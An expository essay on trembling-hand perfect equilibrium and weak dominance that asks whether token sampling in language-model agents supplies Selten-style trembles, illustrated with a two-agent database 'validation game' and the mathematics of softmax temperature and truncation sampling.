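# Token sampling in language models as a source of trembles: does it make weakly dominated behaviour costly?

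## What a tremble is and how a language model picks its words

In game theory, a tremble is an unlikely error in which a player takes an action other than the intended one. The economist Reinhard Selten added trembles to the theory in 1975. They give analysts a reason to rule out weakly dominated choices, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Such a choice does as well as the alternative when the other players act as expected, but it has a lower expected payoff if they occasionally err.

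Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, produce text one piece at a time, usually choosing each piece by a random draw. An agent that runs on such a model will therefore sometimes take an action other than its most likely one. Selten had to assume that players make errors, but in these agents sampling seems to produce them. Whether these errors count as trembles depends on what the game theory requires and on how the sampling works.

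### Equilibrium and weak dominance

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A strategy is a player's rule for choosing. A pure strategy fixes one action, and a mixed strategy spreads probability over several. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, says these probabilities can mean either that the player really is randomising or that somebody else holds those beliefs about what the player will do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others', so nobody gains by switching alone.

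Suppose two software agents maintain a database. Agent 2 prepares and sends a record that is either good (c) or malformed (d). Agent 1 writes the record into the database, either unchecked (a) or after a check that repairs every fault without lowering either agent's payoff (b). Agent 1 must choose before knowing whether the record is good. Both agents get 1 if the database ends up sound and 0 if a malformed record goes in unchecked. In each cell below, agent 1's payoff comes first.

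| | c: good record | d: malformed record |
|---|---|---|
| a: write unchecked | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| b: check first | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

I call this the validation game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through the same payoffs without the database. The monograph translates between game theory and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

Three of the four cells are Nash equilibria. At (a, c), (b, c) and (b, d) both agents get 1, the highest payoff in the game, so neither can gain by switching. At (a, d) both get 0, and either agent could raise this to 1 by switching alone, agent 1 to checking or agent 2 to sending a good record. Mixed strategies add further equilibria. If agent 2 always sends good records, any mixture of a and b is a best reply for agent 1, and if agent 1 always checks, any mixture of c and d is a best reply for agent 2. So in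 some Nash equilibria agent 1 never checks, and in others agent 2 sends only garbage.

Dominance describes what is wrong with those two. One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, consider it obvious that a rational player would never use a strictly dominated strategy, since the player would prefer the alternative under every belief about the others. One strategy weakly dominates another if its payoff is at least as high whatever the others do, and strictly higher in at least one case. In the validation game, b weakly dominates a because the two tie against a good record and b does better against a malformed one. For agent 2, c weakly dominates d because they tie if agent 1 checks and c does better if agent 1 does not.

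Deleting a strictly dominated action leaves a game's equilibria unchanged. A weakly dominated action, however, is still a best reply to some behaviour of the others, so, as Garrido-Merchán warns, deleting it can remove equilibria, and the result depends on the order of deletion. In the validation game, deleting a first leaves agent 2 facing an agent that always checks, so d pays the same as c and is no longer dominated. Deleting d first likewise leaves a undominated. Only deleting both in the same round leaves (b, c) as the sole outcome. Hillas and Kohlberg trace the difficulty to a hidden assumption in any fixed order of deletion, that a strategy deleted in a later round is infinitely more likely than one deleted earlier.

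So the bare definition does not license throwing a out. What the analyst needs is a reason to think that d might actually happen.

### Selten's perturbed game

*Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (Selten, 1975) deals with games that have several steps, where an equilibrium can prescribe foolish behaviour at points that play never reaches. *Sequential irrationality and perfect equilibria* (Farina, 2024) illustrates the problem with a card game. Player 1 may quit, or may offer player 2 $1,000 for guessing correctly whether the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of spades. Player 1 does better by quitting, so player 2 never gets to guess, and a plan to guess "ace of spades" is as consistent with equilibrium as a plan to guess "not the ace of spades". If player 1 makes the offer by mistake, guessing "not the ace of spades" is worth more than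 $980 on average, and guessing "ace of spades" is worth less than $20.

Selten had already proposed a remedy in 1965 that required equilibrium behaviour in every self-contained part of a game. Ten years later he conceded that it did not solve every problem at unreached points, and that calling it "perfect" had been premature.

The new construction does away with unreached points. In van Damme's account, a player at any decision point suffers with some small probability δ from "momentary insanity", and in that state an unspecified psychological mechanism takes each available action with positive probability. Suppose the player means to take action x with probability s(x), and a lapse produces x with probability σ(x). Then x happens with probability

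(1 − δ) · s(x) + δ · σ(x).

The chance of a lapse does not depend on what the player meant to do. Selten also assumes that lapses are independent across decision points and players. In the validation game, suppose agent 2 means to send a good record but lapses with probability 0.02, and in a lapse is equally likely to send a good or a malformed record. A malformed record then arrives with probability 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. This probability that the other party takes the unintended action is the tremble rate, ε.

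Farina describes the perturbed game without the psychology, by requiring every action at every decision point to have at least some small positive probability. The players do as well as they can within that constraint, so each perturbed game has its own equilibria. An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of the perturbed games for at least one sequence of minimum probabilities shrinking to zero. Selten proved that every finite game in which players never forget anything they knew or did has such an equilibrium.

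In the validation game, trembles give agent 1 the missing reason to check. If agent 2 trembles at rate ε, writing unchecked earns agent 1 1 × (1 − ε) + 0 × ε = 1 − ε, or 0.99 when ε = 0.01, while checking earns 1. Likewise, if agent 1 skips the check with probability ε, agent 2 earns 1 − ε from a malformed record and 1 from a good one. If every action must have a probability of at least 0.01, each agent therefore plays its bad action with probability exactly 0.01, and an unchecked write coincides with a malformed record once in 10,000 plays on average. As the minimum probability approaches zero, this equilibrium, the only one in each perturbed game, approaches (b, c). The equilibria (a, c) and (b, d) are not limits of equilibria in the perturbed games.

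That outcome is one case of a general result. Van Damme reports that in any two-player game with simultaneous choices, the perfect equilibria are exactly the equilibria in which neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. With three or more players, perfect equilibria still contain no weakly dominated strategies, but an equilibrium without such strategies may not be perfect.

The calculation ranks the actions the same way for any ε above zero, but the size of the penalty depends on ε. If a weakly dominated action loses L when the other party trembles, its expected loss is εL. Selten's limit depends only on the sign of that loss. In the validation game L is 1, so at a tremble rate of one in a million, skipping the check loses a millionth of a point on average.

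The argument also doesn't require anyone to actually make a mistake. Hillas and Kohlberg call a choice "admissibly rational" if it is best against each of a sequence of beliefs, where every belief gives some weight to every possibility and the sequence converges on what the player really expects. Under this definition, the tremble is in the player's beliefs rather than in the other player's actions. Token sampling is interesting because it could produce actual mistakes that an observer could count.

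The phrase "at least one sequence" makes the concept more permissive than it may look. In a game from Van Damme, player 1 can stay out, which gives both players a payoff of 2, or enter by one of two doors, t and b. Player 2 picks left or right without knowing whether player 1 entered. The pick makes no difference if player 1 stays out. If player 1 enters, left gives player 2 a payoff of 1 through either door, while right gives 0 after t and 2 (a number chosen for convenience) after b. Right is therefore the better pick if player 1 is more likely to enter by b than by t by mistake, and left is better if t is more likely. Staying out combined with "right" counts as perfect because some pattern of mistakes supports it, however odd that pattern may be. Later refinements restrict which mistakes are likely. The issue doesn't arise in the validation game, because each agent has only one possible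 mistake.

An agent that acts in several steps and may tremble at each one must also allow for its own future errors. Van Damme gives an example in which player 1 either keeps a decision or hands it to player 2. Whoever decides can produce an outcome worth 1 to player 1 or an outcome worth 0, and both players prefer the first. Keeping the decision and then choosing well guarantees player 1 a payoff of 1, so as a complete plan it weakly dominates handing over. But if player 1 errs at the later step with probability 0.02 and player 2 errs with probability 0.01, handing over has an expected payoff of 0.99 and keeping has one of 0.98, so the weakly dominated plan is better. This cannot happen in the validation game, because the check never fails, but it might if a language model did the checking.

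### From logits to tokens

A language model produces text one token at a time rather than choosing from a list of actions. A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary that commonly has tens of thousands of entries or more. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling program turns the logits into probabilities, draws one token, and appends it to the text. The model then scores the whole vocabulary again using the longer text, and this repeats until the program draws an end marker or reaches a length limit.

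The step from scores to probabilities uses the softmax formula. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature. The exponential function makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The operator of the system, or the developer who calls the model, usually sets T.

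Suppose agent 2 in the validation game is partway through a record and has reached the month in a date. The database accepts only two-digit months. To keep the arithmetic short, assume there are only three candidate tokens.

| Candidate token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03 | 4 | 0.867 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.117 | 0.018 |
| March | 0 | 0.016 | 0.0003 |

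At T = 1 the three exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 63.0, and 54.6/63.0 is 0.867. At T = 0.5 the logits double before exponentiation. The ratio between any two probabilities is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T), so halving the temperature squares it, and "03" goes from about 7 times as likely as "3" to about 55 times as likely. If everything else in the record is right, the chance of a malformed record falls from 0.133 to 0.018. Agent 1's expected loss from skipping the check falls by the same amount, without any change to the model.

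Game theorists also use this formula to model imperfect players, with expected payoffs in place of logits. In Garrido-Merchán's example, with three actions worth 1, 0.5 and 0, the best action has probability 0.506 at a temperature of 1 and 0.993 at a temperature of 0.1. Because the probabilities depend on payoffs, mistakes that lose more payoff are automatically rarer. A logit, however, is a score that training has produced for a piece of text. It may follow the payoffs closely or hardly at all, so a language model's worse mistakes are not necessarily rarer.

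As the temperature T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Setting T to zero would mean dividing by zero, so software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. A very high temperature flattens the distribution towards equal chances for every token in the vocabulary, which produces gibberish.

Developers also commonly cut off the tail of the distribution before drawing, because tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens can add up to a noticeable chance of nonsense. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. Min-p sampling keeps each token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. All three methods set the probability of every other token to exactly zero and rescale the remaining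 probabilities to sum to 1. In the T = 1 column above, a k of 2, a p of 0.9 or a min-p fraction of 0.1 would each remove "March" and leave "03" and "3" with probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119.

### From tokens to actions

An agent usually turns text into action through a tool call. The developer describes the available tools to the model, and the model produces a string in an agreed format that names a tool and fills in its arguments. A surrounding program reads the string, runs the tool, and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. Agent 1's two actions might be to call a tool that writes a record straight away, or to call a tool that validates the record first and then write it. The two strings would first differ at the token where the tool's name begins. If the program cannot read the string, no tool runs. Many programs then return an error message and let the model try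 again, an outcome that the two-by-two table leaves out.

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that the surrounding program would treat as that action. There may be many such strings, because spacing, field order and the wording of comments can vary without changing what the tool does. Sampling a token other than the most likely one is therefore often not a tremble, although a single wrong digit can make a valid record malformed.

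Even a very small error rate per token can produce a substantial tremble rate over a long string. Suppose a record needs 200 tokens, all of which have to be right, and at each position the right token has probability 0.999 given that the earlier ones were right. The whole record is then right with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82, so the tremble rate is about 0.18. If the probability per token rises to 0.9999, the tremble rate drops to about 0.02. The ε in the validation game is this tremble rate for the whole string.

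A language model has a fixed vocabulary and a length limit, so the number of strings it can produce is very large but finite, and Selten's original definition of a mistake applies. Flesch, Kops and colleagues (2025), in *A general definition of perfect equilibrium*, point out that for finite sets of actions, a mistake in Selten's sense just means that every action has strictly positive probability. No player could satisfy that condition with a continuum of actions, such as all the numbers between 0 and 1, so the definition would have to be rebuilt for that case.

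Sampling can stand in for Selten's trembles if it has three properties. The first is full support, meaning that every available action has a probability above zero. If agent 2's chance of sending a malformed record is exactly zero, the check adds nothing to agent 1's payoff, which is 1 either way.

The errors also have to be independent of one another. The figure of 1 − ε is correct only if malformed records are as common when agent 1 skips the check as at other times. The expected loss from skipping in the validation game is the probability of a malformed record given that agent 1 skips. If agent 1 happened to skip only when the record was good, that loss would be zero however often agent 2 erred. If skips and malformed records tended to occur together, it would be larger than ε.

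The randomness must also be present when the agent acts. Training at a temperature of 1 does not protect a deployed system that decodes greedily, and a tremble in an agent's choice of words supports the argument only if it can change the tool call.

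## The view that sampling noise makes weakly dominated behaviour costly

The argument is that token sampling makes agents err, these errors (trembles) make weakly dominated actions lose payoff on average, and training moves agents away from actions that lose payoff. On this view, an analyst can therefore leave out weakly dominated behaviour when predicting what trained agents will do.

### From softmax to a prediction

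The argument starts with softmax, which gives every token a positive probability. At a temperature of 1, a token whose logit is 30 below the top token's is about 10 trillion times less likely, but it can still come up. Every string therefore has a positive probability, and so does every action that at least one string triggers. Because the number of strings is finite, one of these probabilities is the smallest, and it serves as the minimum probability that defines a perturbed game.

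Agent 2 will therefore send a malformed record now and then, and skipping the check will lose agent 1 εL on average. If the other party can go wrong in several ways, the expected loss is

ε₁L₁ + ε₂L₂ + ε₃L₃ + …,

where εⱼ is the probability of error j and Lⱼ is how much worse the weakly dominated action does than the better alternative when that error happens. Weak dominance means that none of the losses is negative and that, if the two actions tie when nobody errs, at least one is positive. The sum is then positive whenever every error is possible, and the analyst can be sure of this without knowing which errors are common.

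The loss can be large. At a tremble rate of 0.01, an agent that writes 10,000 unchecked records a day puts about 100 malformed ones into the database. If each costs $50 to clean up, skipping the check costs about $5,000 a day.

Suppose agent 1 is learning and currently skips with probability x. Its average payoff is 1 − xεL, so lowering x raises the payoff at a constant rate of εL. A learner that adjusts x to increase its average reward therefore keeps moving towards checking. It doesn't have to understand the game or know that agent 2 makes mistakes, as long as its reward reflects the records that agent 2 actually sends.

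So the analyst drops a and d and predicts (b, c). But the argument covers only one round of deletion. Some actions become weakly dominated only after a and d are deleted, because they were useful against one of them. The deleted actions still occur at the tremble rate, so a newly dominated action may still be worth taking.

### The theorems behind the argument

Two theorems connect trembles with weak dominance. By one of them, an action is not weakly dominated exactly when it is a best reply to some full-support belief, one that gives every combination of the others' actions a positive probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* proves the counterpart for strict dominance, that an action is strictly dominated exactly when it is not a best reply to any belief, with or without full support. Lecture slides from Columbia University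 credit the strict-dominance result to David Pearce's work of 1984.

One direction follows from the sum above. If every error is possible, the weakly dominated action has a lower expected payoff, so it cannot be a best reply. The other direction is less obvious, because an action may be dominated by a mixture of other actions. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this for strict dominance with a small game. Adding a third column, where all the player's actions have the same payoff, turns it into a case of weak dominance. The cells show one player's payoffs.

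| | Left | Right | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Bottom | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A coin toss between Top and Middle weakly dominates Bottom, with average payoffs of 2, 2 and 1 against Bottom's 1, 1 and 1. Comparing the actions only in pairs would miss this, because Top and Middle each do worse than Bottom in one column. Bottom is a best reply only for a player who is certain of Idle. If the chance of Idle is 0.99, Bottom still yields 1 and the coin toss yields 1.01 on average, so at least one of Top and Middle must have an expected payoff of 1.01 or more.

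The opposite can happen too. If Bottom's payoffs were 3, 3 and 1, it would weakly dominate the coin toss, even though Top and Middle would each be undominated. An agent that samples is playing a mixture, so the analyst has to check the mixture for dominance as well as the actions in it.

*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) makes the same point about beliefs with a two-player game in which one equilibrium uses a weakly dominated choice. Player 2 can justify that choice only if certain of what player 1 did. If player 2 has any doubt, the alternative is the only rational choice.

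Van Damme reports the other theorem, that an equilibrium of a two-player game with simultaneous choices is perfect exactly when neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. Most of the proof follows from the theorem about beliefs. Suppose player 1 uses s and player 2 uses t in an equilibrium, and neither strategy is weakly dominated. Then s is a best reply to some full-support belief m about player 2. Now suppose player 2 plays t with probability 1 − δ and m with probability δ. Because expected payoffs are averages and s is a best reply to both t and m, s is also a best reply to the mixture. The same construction works for player 2. As δ shrinks to zero, the mixtures approach the original equilibrium, so that equilibrium is perfect. Conversely, a weakly dominated strategy is not a best reply to any full-support mixture, so no sequence of trembles can support it.

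The case for sampling noise depends only on that last sentence, which holds for every pattern of errors, including a language model's. The rest of the theorem implies that, in a two-player game, an analyst who knows only that errors happen can rule out equilibria with weakly dominated strategies and no others. Miltersen (2008), in *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard*, notes that a computer can efficiently check whether a given two-player equilibrium contains such strategies, using linear programming. The theorem's equivalence fails with three or more players.

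Deployed agents' error rates never reach zero, so a definition that doesn't depend on a limit suits them better. *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* (2014) calls a combination of strategies an ε-perfect equilibrium if every action has a positive probability and any action with a probability above ε is a best reply. The probability of each mistake is therefore at most ε. If ε is 0.01, agent 1 skips the check and agent 2 sends a malformed record at most 1% of the time each.

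### Why a tiny tremble is enough for a perfect optimiser

A perfect optimiser always takes the action with the highest expected payoff, however small the margin, so shrinking ε never changes its choice.

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) go further and use the tremble only to break ties, without giving it a numerical size. In their model, a player has a ranked list of theories about what the others will do, and consults a lower theory only to break ties left by the ones above it. Agent 1's main theory is that the record is good, which makes skipping and checking equally attractive. Its next theory is that the record is malformed, which makes checking better, so it checks. With suitable restrictions on the lists, the equilibria of this model are the perfect equilibria.

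Computing with an actual ε is harder. Farina describes a method for two-player zero-sum games. Every such game has a positive threshold, and solving the perturbed game exactly at any ε up to that threshold is enough to find the limiting equilibrium. But the threshold is so small that the solver has to work in exact fractions, which makes it extremely slow. A much faster method starts with a larger ε, tests whether the solution would remain valid as ε shrinks further, and tries a smaller value if it wouldn't. In the validation game at a tremble rate of 10⁻¹⁷, ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ to 1, which turns the comparison back into a tie.

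Agents that are merely good at optimising need a larger ε. Suppose agent 1 chooses by applying softmax to expected payoffs, with a temperature τ that measures how loosely it follows them. It skips the check with probability

1 / (1 + exp(εL/τ)).

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1, this is 0.475 when τ is 0.1, 0.269 when τ is 0.01 and about 0.00005 when τ is 0.001. This agent's behaviour depends on the ratio of εL to τ. A perfect optimiser is the special case in which τ is zero and any positive loss is decisive.

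### What Garrido-Merchán claims about trained agents

Garrido-Merchán makes the step from expected cost to learned behaviour most directly, though for reinforcement learners in general and not for token sampling. An ε-greedy learner usually takes the action with the highest estimated payoff, but with a small probability it explores by picking an action at random. According to Garrido-Merchán, such a learner "implicitly targets" trembling-hand perfect equilibria. The monograph's worked example covers a and d in the validation game. Garrido-Merchán concludes there that an agent trained with any exploration noise "will be pushed off both and onto the undominated pair", and draws the same conclusion for an agent deployed on hardware that sometimes executes the wrong action.

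This is an interpretation, not a theorem. After defining perfection, Garrido-Merchán makes the claim in an informal translation into reinforcement-learning terms and again in a numerical example. The example compares the payoffs of the two actions at a tremble rate of 0.01, but doesn't specify or simulate a learning rule. A summary table in the monograph classes the link between perfection and robustness to execution noise as a "structural analogy", the weakest of its three grades. Garrido-Merchán uses that grade when two ideas have the same form but the match fails in some cases or needs an assumption that doesn't hold in general.

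The claim is correct for ε-greedy learners with accurate payoff estimates. Suppose each agent explores with probability 0.02 and, when exploring, picks either action with equal probability. Each then takes its bad action at least 1% of the time, so the expected payoff is at most 0.99 for agent 1 if it skips the check and for agent 2 if it sends a malformed record. Each agent estimates that its good action is better and chooses it whenever it isn't exploring.

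Garrido-Merchán also discusses Boltzmann exploration, in which a learner applies softmax to its estimated payoffs and gradually lowers τ. Mistakes that cause larger losses are then rarer, and Garrido-Merchán links this to proper equilibrium, Roger Myerson's stricter version of perfection, in which a mistake that loses more must be much less likely than one that loses less. The validation game is a counterexample. Each agent's loss from its bad action equals the other agent's error rate. If agent 1 skips about half the time, agent 2 loses a lot by sending malformed records, so it hardly ever sends one. Agent 1 then loses almost nothing by skipping and has little reason to stop.

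When τ is 0.1, the softmax formula has an equilibrium in which agent 1 skips 48% of the time and agent 2 sends a malformed record 0.8% of the time. Lowering τ to 0.05 raises agent 1's rate to almost exactly half and cuts agent 2's to about 1 in 22,000. There is also an equilibrium in which both agents err equally often, at 16% each when τ is 0.1, and this one does approach (b, c) as τ falls. But it is unstable at these temperatures. If both agents adjust gradually towards their softmax replies, any small difference between their error rates grows until one agent errs often and the other rarely.

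Token sampling might avoid this problem because logits need not depend on payoffs. If agent 2 mistypes a date once in 100 records, however serious the mistake, agent 1 always has the same reason to check, and lowering τ does move it towards checking.

### An older argument from annealing

McDonald and Wagner had already used a temperature to generate trembles. They adapted simulated annealing, a search technique that occasionally accepts a change for the worse to avoid getting stuck. For each player in turn, the program proposes a different strategy. It accepts the proposal if the player's payoff would rise or stay the same. If the payoff would fall by Δ, it accepts with probability exp(−Δ/τ), where τ is the temperature. The program multiplies τ by a fixed fraction after each round, so changes for the worse become rarer. McDonald and Wagner identify these changes with Selten's mistakes and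 claim to prove that the process can converge to a perfect equilibrium.

The proof does not fully support the claim. Under one of the theorem's conditions, the probability of accepting a worse strategy goes to zero as the temperature goes to infinity, but exp(−Δ/τ) approaches 1 in that limit. This may be a slip, since the program lowers the temperature. A more serious problem is that the proof relies on a convergence result for ordinary simulated annealing, which searches for the best value of one fixed function. In a game, each player's payoffs change when another player changes strategy.

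McDonald and Wagner tested the method on a three-player game that Selten had used to illustrate perfection. They report convergence to the perfect equilibrium but call the results preliminary. Two of the three players were mixing, although each should have settled on a single action.

Like the softmax agent, the method does little to discourage small losses. In the validation game, with a tremble rate of 0.01 and τ at 0.1, it would accept a switch from checking to skipping about 90% of the time. McDonald and Wagner's temperature also acts on payoffs and falls during the search, whereas a language model's acts on logits and usually stays at the value the operator sets.

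### What the argument still assumes

A tiny ε can decide between two actions only if they tie exactly when nobody errs. They do in the validation game, where checking uses no resources. A real check takes time and tokens. If this lowers the payoff by k, skipping is better whenever the record is good, so it is no longer weakly dominated, and checking is worthwhile only if εL is greater than k. At a tremble rate of 0.01 and a loss of 1, a check that lowers the payoff by 0.02 isn't worth making. The theorems don't cover this case, so the analyst has to estimate ε and L.

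The learner also has to encounter the errors. Suppose agent 2's tremble rate is one in a million and agent 1 skips the check in 100,000 training episodes. There is about a 90% chance that agent 1 never meets a malformed record, and so has no evidence against skipping. If it does meet one, the reward also has to reflect the damage. A grader that only checks whether agent 1 finished the task would give the same score to a sound database and a corrupted one. It is also unclear how fast a learner responds to a difference as small as εL, compared with everything else that changes its behaviour, and whether the training of language models works like this at all.

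An agent that acts in several steps can also make mistakes while carrying out the better plan. In van Damme's example, a player can keep a decision or hand it over, and the risk of such mistakes may make the weakly dominated plan the wiser one. Farina notes that Selten's perfect equilibria can contain weakly dominated strategies in games with several steps. Van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium excludes them by having each player allow for the others' future mistakes but not its own. An analyst who relies on it has to assume that agent 1 treats its own later tool calls as reliable but agent 2's as fallible, even though the same model may be producing both.

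The sampler must still provide full support, independent errors and randomness in deployment. The argument also requires a finite number of actions. For games with infinitely many, Flesch and colleagues prove only that, under a mild condition, perfect equilibrium strategies are limits of undominated ones. Language models do have finitely many actions, but this doesn't ensure that a particular string remains possible after truncation, or that the surrounding program will act on it.

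## The view that sampling is not execution error

Selten's perturbed game separates a player's decision from the mechanism that picks the action during a lapse. A language model has no obvious counterpart to this division. It computes one distribution over the next token, and the sampler draws from it. That distribution may be the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. If so, an agent that draws a low-probability token is still following its policy and hasn't made an error.

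Selten also assumes that lapses at different decision points are independent. A sampler uses a fresh random number for each token, but the model computes each token's probabilities from the text so far, including the tokens already drawn. An odd token early in a record can therefore change all the text that follows.

### Slip or policy

Counting an agent's actions cannot show which of them were lapses. Suppose agent 2 in the validation game sends a malformed record 1% of the time. It might always intend to send a good record but lapse 2% of the time, and be equally likely to send either kind during a lapse. It might instead lapse 1% of the time and deliberately send a malformed record in about 0.5% of the remaining cases. Or it might never lapse and deliberately randomize, sending a malformed record with probability 1%. Agent 1 would see the same frequencies in all three cases.

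To separate slips from policy, an analyst needs other evidence of what the agent meant to do. Many agents write out their reasoning before they call a tool, and the conclusion of that reasoning could count as the intention. If agent 1 concludes that it should check the record but then calls the tool that writes the record without checking it, the call is a slip. But sampling produces the reasoning too. Suppose agent 1 concludes in 3% of runs that it should skip the check, and then skips it. In the other 97% it concludes that it should check, but one tool call in 1,000 departs from that conclusion. Agent 1 then skips the check in about 3.1% of runs, and only about one skip in 32 is a slip. The other skips follow from a decision that a different draw might have reversed. This reading also assumes that the written conclusion leads to the tool call, which may not be true.

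An alternative is to define the intention as the action the agent takes under greedy decoding, but this can make the agent's most common action a mistake. Suppose agent 1 begins its reasoning with one of four words. Three of them have a probability of 0.2 each and always lead to a check. The fourth has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to a skip. At a temperature of 1, agent 1 checks 60% of the time, yet greedy decoding picks the fourth word and skips every time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the share of checks to 43%.

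On this view, the agent has no intention apart from the distribution it samples from. An agent that skips 1% of the time is therefore playing a weakly dominated mixed strategy, because moving that 1% to checking never lowers the payoff and sometimes raises it. Any agent that gives every action positive probability plays a weakly dominated strategy whenever one of its actions is weakly dominated. In Selten's perturbed game, agent 1 skips with probability 0.01 because that is the minimum the rules allow. If the distribution is the policy, training could have produced a lower probability, and the analyst has to explain why it didn't.

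The temperature setting gives some support to the view that sampling is execution error. An operator who raises it makes rare tokens more common without changing the model, much as a shaky hand would. But when developers train a model on rewards for sampled outputs, they change the distribution that the sampler draws from. Training can therefore change how often the model makes errors that lower the reward, whereas the frequency of Selten's lapses can't be changed this way.

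### What an opponent needs to know

One reply is that the reason for agent 2's malformed records does not matter to agent 1. At a given rate of malformed records, skipping the check lowers agent 1's expected payoff by the same amount whether agent 2 slipped or followed its policy. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, prove that in finite games, shrinking trembles correspond to ranked lists of theories about what the other players will do. For every such list, some sequence of shrinking trembles ranks the player's options in the same way, and every convergent sequence of trembles contains a subsequence that comes from such a list. This result supports the reply because it does not depend on why the unlikely action occurs.

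The reply is harder to defend when the opponent sees an odd action and has to respond to it. In a game from van Damme, player 1 can either take a sure payoff of 2, leaving player 2 with 0, or enter a second stage in which both choose A or B at the same time. If both choose A, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose B, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 3. If they choose differently, both get 0.

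Suppose player 1 plans to take the sure 2, and to choose B if the second stage occurs anyway. Player 2 knows this and then sees player 1 enter. If entering was a slip, player 1 will return to the plan and choose B, so player 2 should also choose B. If entering was deliberate, choosing B makes no sense, because it gives player 1 at most 1, which is less than the sure 2. Player 1 must be aiming for the 3, so player 2 should choose A.

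The opponent needs to know how likely the odd action is and how likely each outcome is after it. Under Selten's independence assumption, the action doesn't affect the rest of the plan, so the opponent can work out the later probabilities from that plan. With a language model, the odd action becomes part of the context, and the model may either continue as if it had intended the action or correct it. An observer with access to the model can rerun it from that point and count the outcomes without deciding whether the first action was a slip, but an opponent that meets the agent only once has to guess.

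### Which errors are more likely

The best choice may depend on which errors are more likely, even before anyone has made one. In van Damme's game with two doors, player 1 gets 2 by staying out. Entering by door t gives player 1 a payoff of 3 if player 2 picks left and 1 if player 2 picks right, while door b always gives 0. Player 2 should pick left if a mistaken player 1 is more likely to have entered by t, and right if b is more likely. Staying out combined with "right" is a perfect equilibrium, but only because the definition of perfection allows b, the worse mistake, to be more likely than t.

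Myerson (1978) closed this gap with proper equilibrium in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*. For a small number ε, every action must have a positive probability, and if one action gives a lower payoff than another against the others' behaviour, its probability must be at most ε times the other's. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such strategies as ε goes to zero. Since b is a worse mistake than t, player 1 must play b far less often than t. Player 2 should therefore pick left, and player 1 should enter by t and get a payoff of 3, so staying out combined with "right" is not a proper equilibrium.

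Door b is strictly dominated, because staying out always gives player 1 a higher payoff. If door b did not exist, left would be player 2's only sensible choice, and the combination where player 1 stays out and player 2 chooses right would not be perfect. So adding an action that no sensible player would choose can create a new perfect equilibrium. A language model has an enormous number of such actions, since most of the strings it could produce are useless.

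Van Damme suggests that worse mistakes may be rarer because players put more effort into preventing them. *Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) criticises Myerson's proper equilibrium for assuming this pattern without justifying it. Token sampling doesn't justify it either, because tokens with worse payoffs need not have lower logits. For example, a model may be as likely to get a digit wrong in a bank account number as in a comment.

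Akira Okada's strictly perfect equilibrium, introduced in 1981, requires no assumption about the pattern of trembles. A perfect equilibrium has to survive at least one pattern of shrinking trembles, while a strictly perfect one has to survive all of them. In the validation game, checking and sending good records is strictly perfect because each agent's good action is better whenever the other agent has any chance of erring. An analyst who knows only that every action is possible can therefore predict (b, c).

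Other games have no strictly perfect equilibrium. Suppose agent 2 can make two kinds of mistake, sending a wrong date or sending a duplicate, and agent 1 has time either to repair dates or to remove duplicates, but not both. If dates are wrong in 0.6% of records and duplicates make up 0.4%, the date check gives a sound database 99.6% of the time and the duplicate check 99.4%. If the two rates are reversed, the duplicate check is better. Neither check is best for every pattern of mistakes, however rare the mistakes become. Knowing that agent 2 samples its tokens doesn't help agent 1 choose, because the choice depends on which mistake agent 2 makes more often.

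### Errors that occur together

With three or more players, it also matters whether the opponents' errors are correlated. Van Damme notes that the full-support belief that justifies a strategy that isn't weakly dominated may correlate one opponent's errors with another's. Selten's trembles are independent, so perfection allows fewer beliefs. In two-player games, each player has only one opponent, so the independence requirement has no effect and perfection coincides with the absence of weakly dominated strategies.

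A three-player game that Selten devised in 1975 illustrates the difference. Player 1 can hand the decision to player 3 or pass to player 2. If player 1 passes, player 2 can stop the game, which gives everyone 1, or forward the decision to player 3. Player 3 chooses up or down without knowing who handed over the decision. The payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3, in that order, are as follows.

| Who hands the decision to player 3 | Up | Down |
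|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 2 |
| Player 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 4, 4, 0 |

In one equilibrium, player 1 hands over directly, player 3 picks down, and player 2 never has to act but would stop the game if given the chance. Player 1 gets 3 and would get only 1 by passing, while player 3 gets 2 and would get 0 by picking up. No strategy here is weakly dominated, because players 1 and 3 would each lose by switching, and player 2 does better by stopping than by forwarding if player 1 passes and player 3 picks up.

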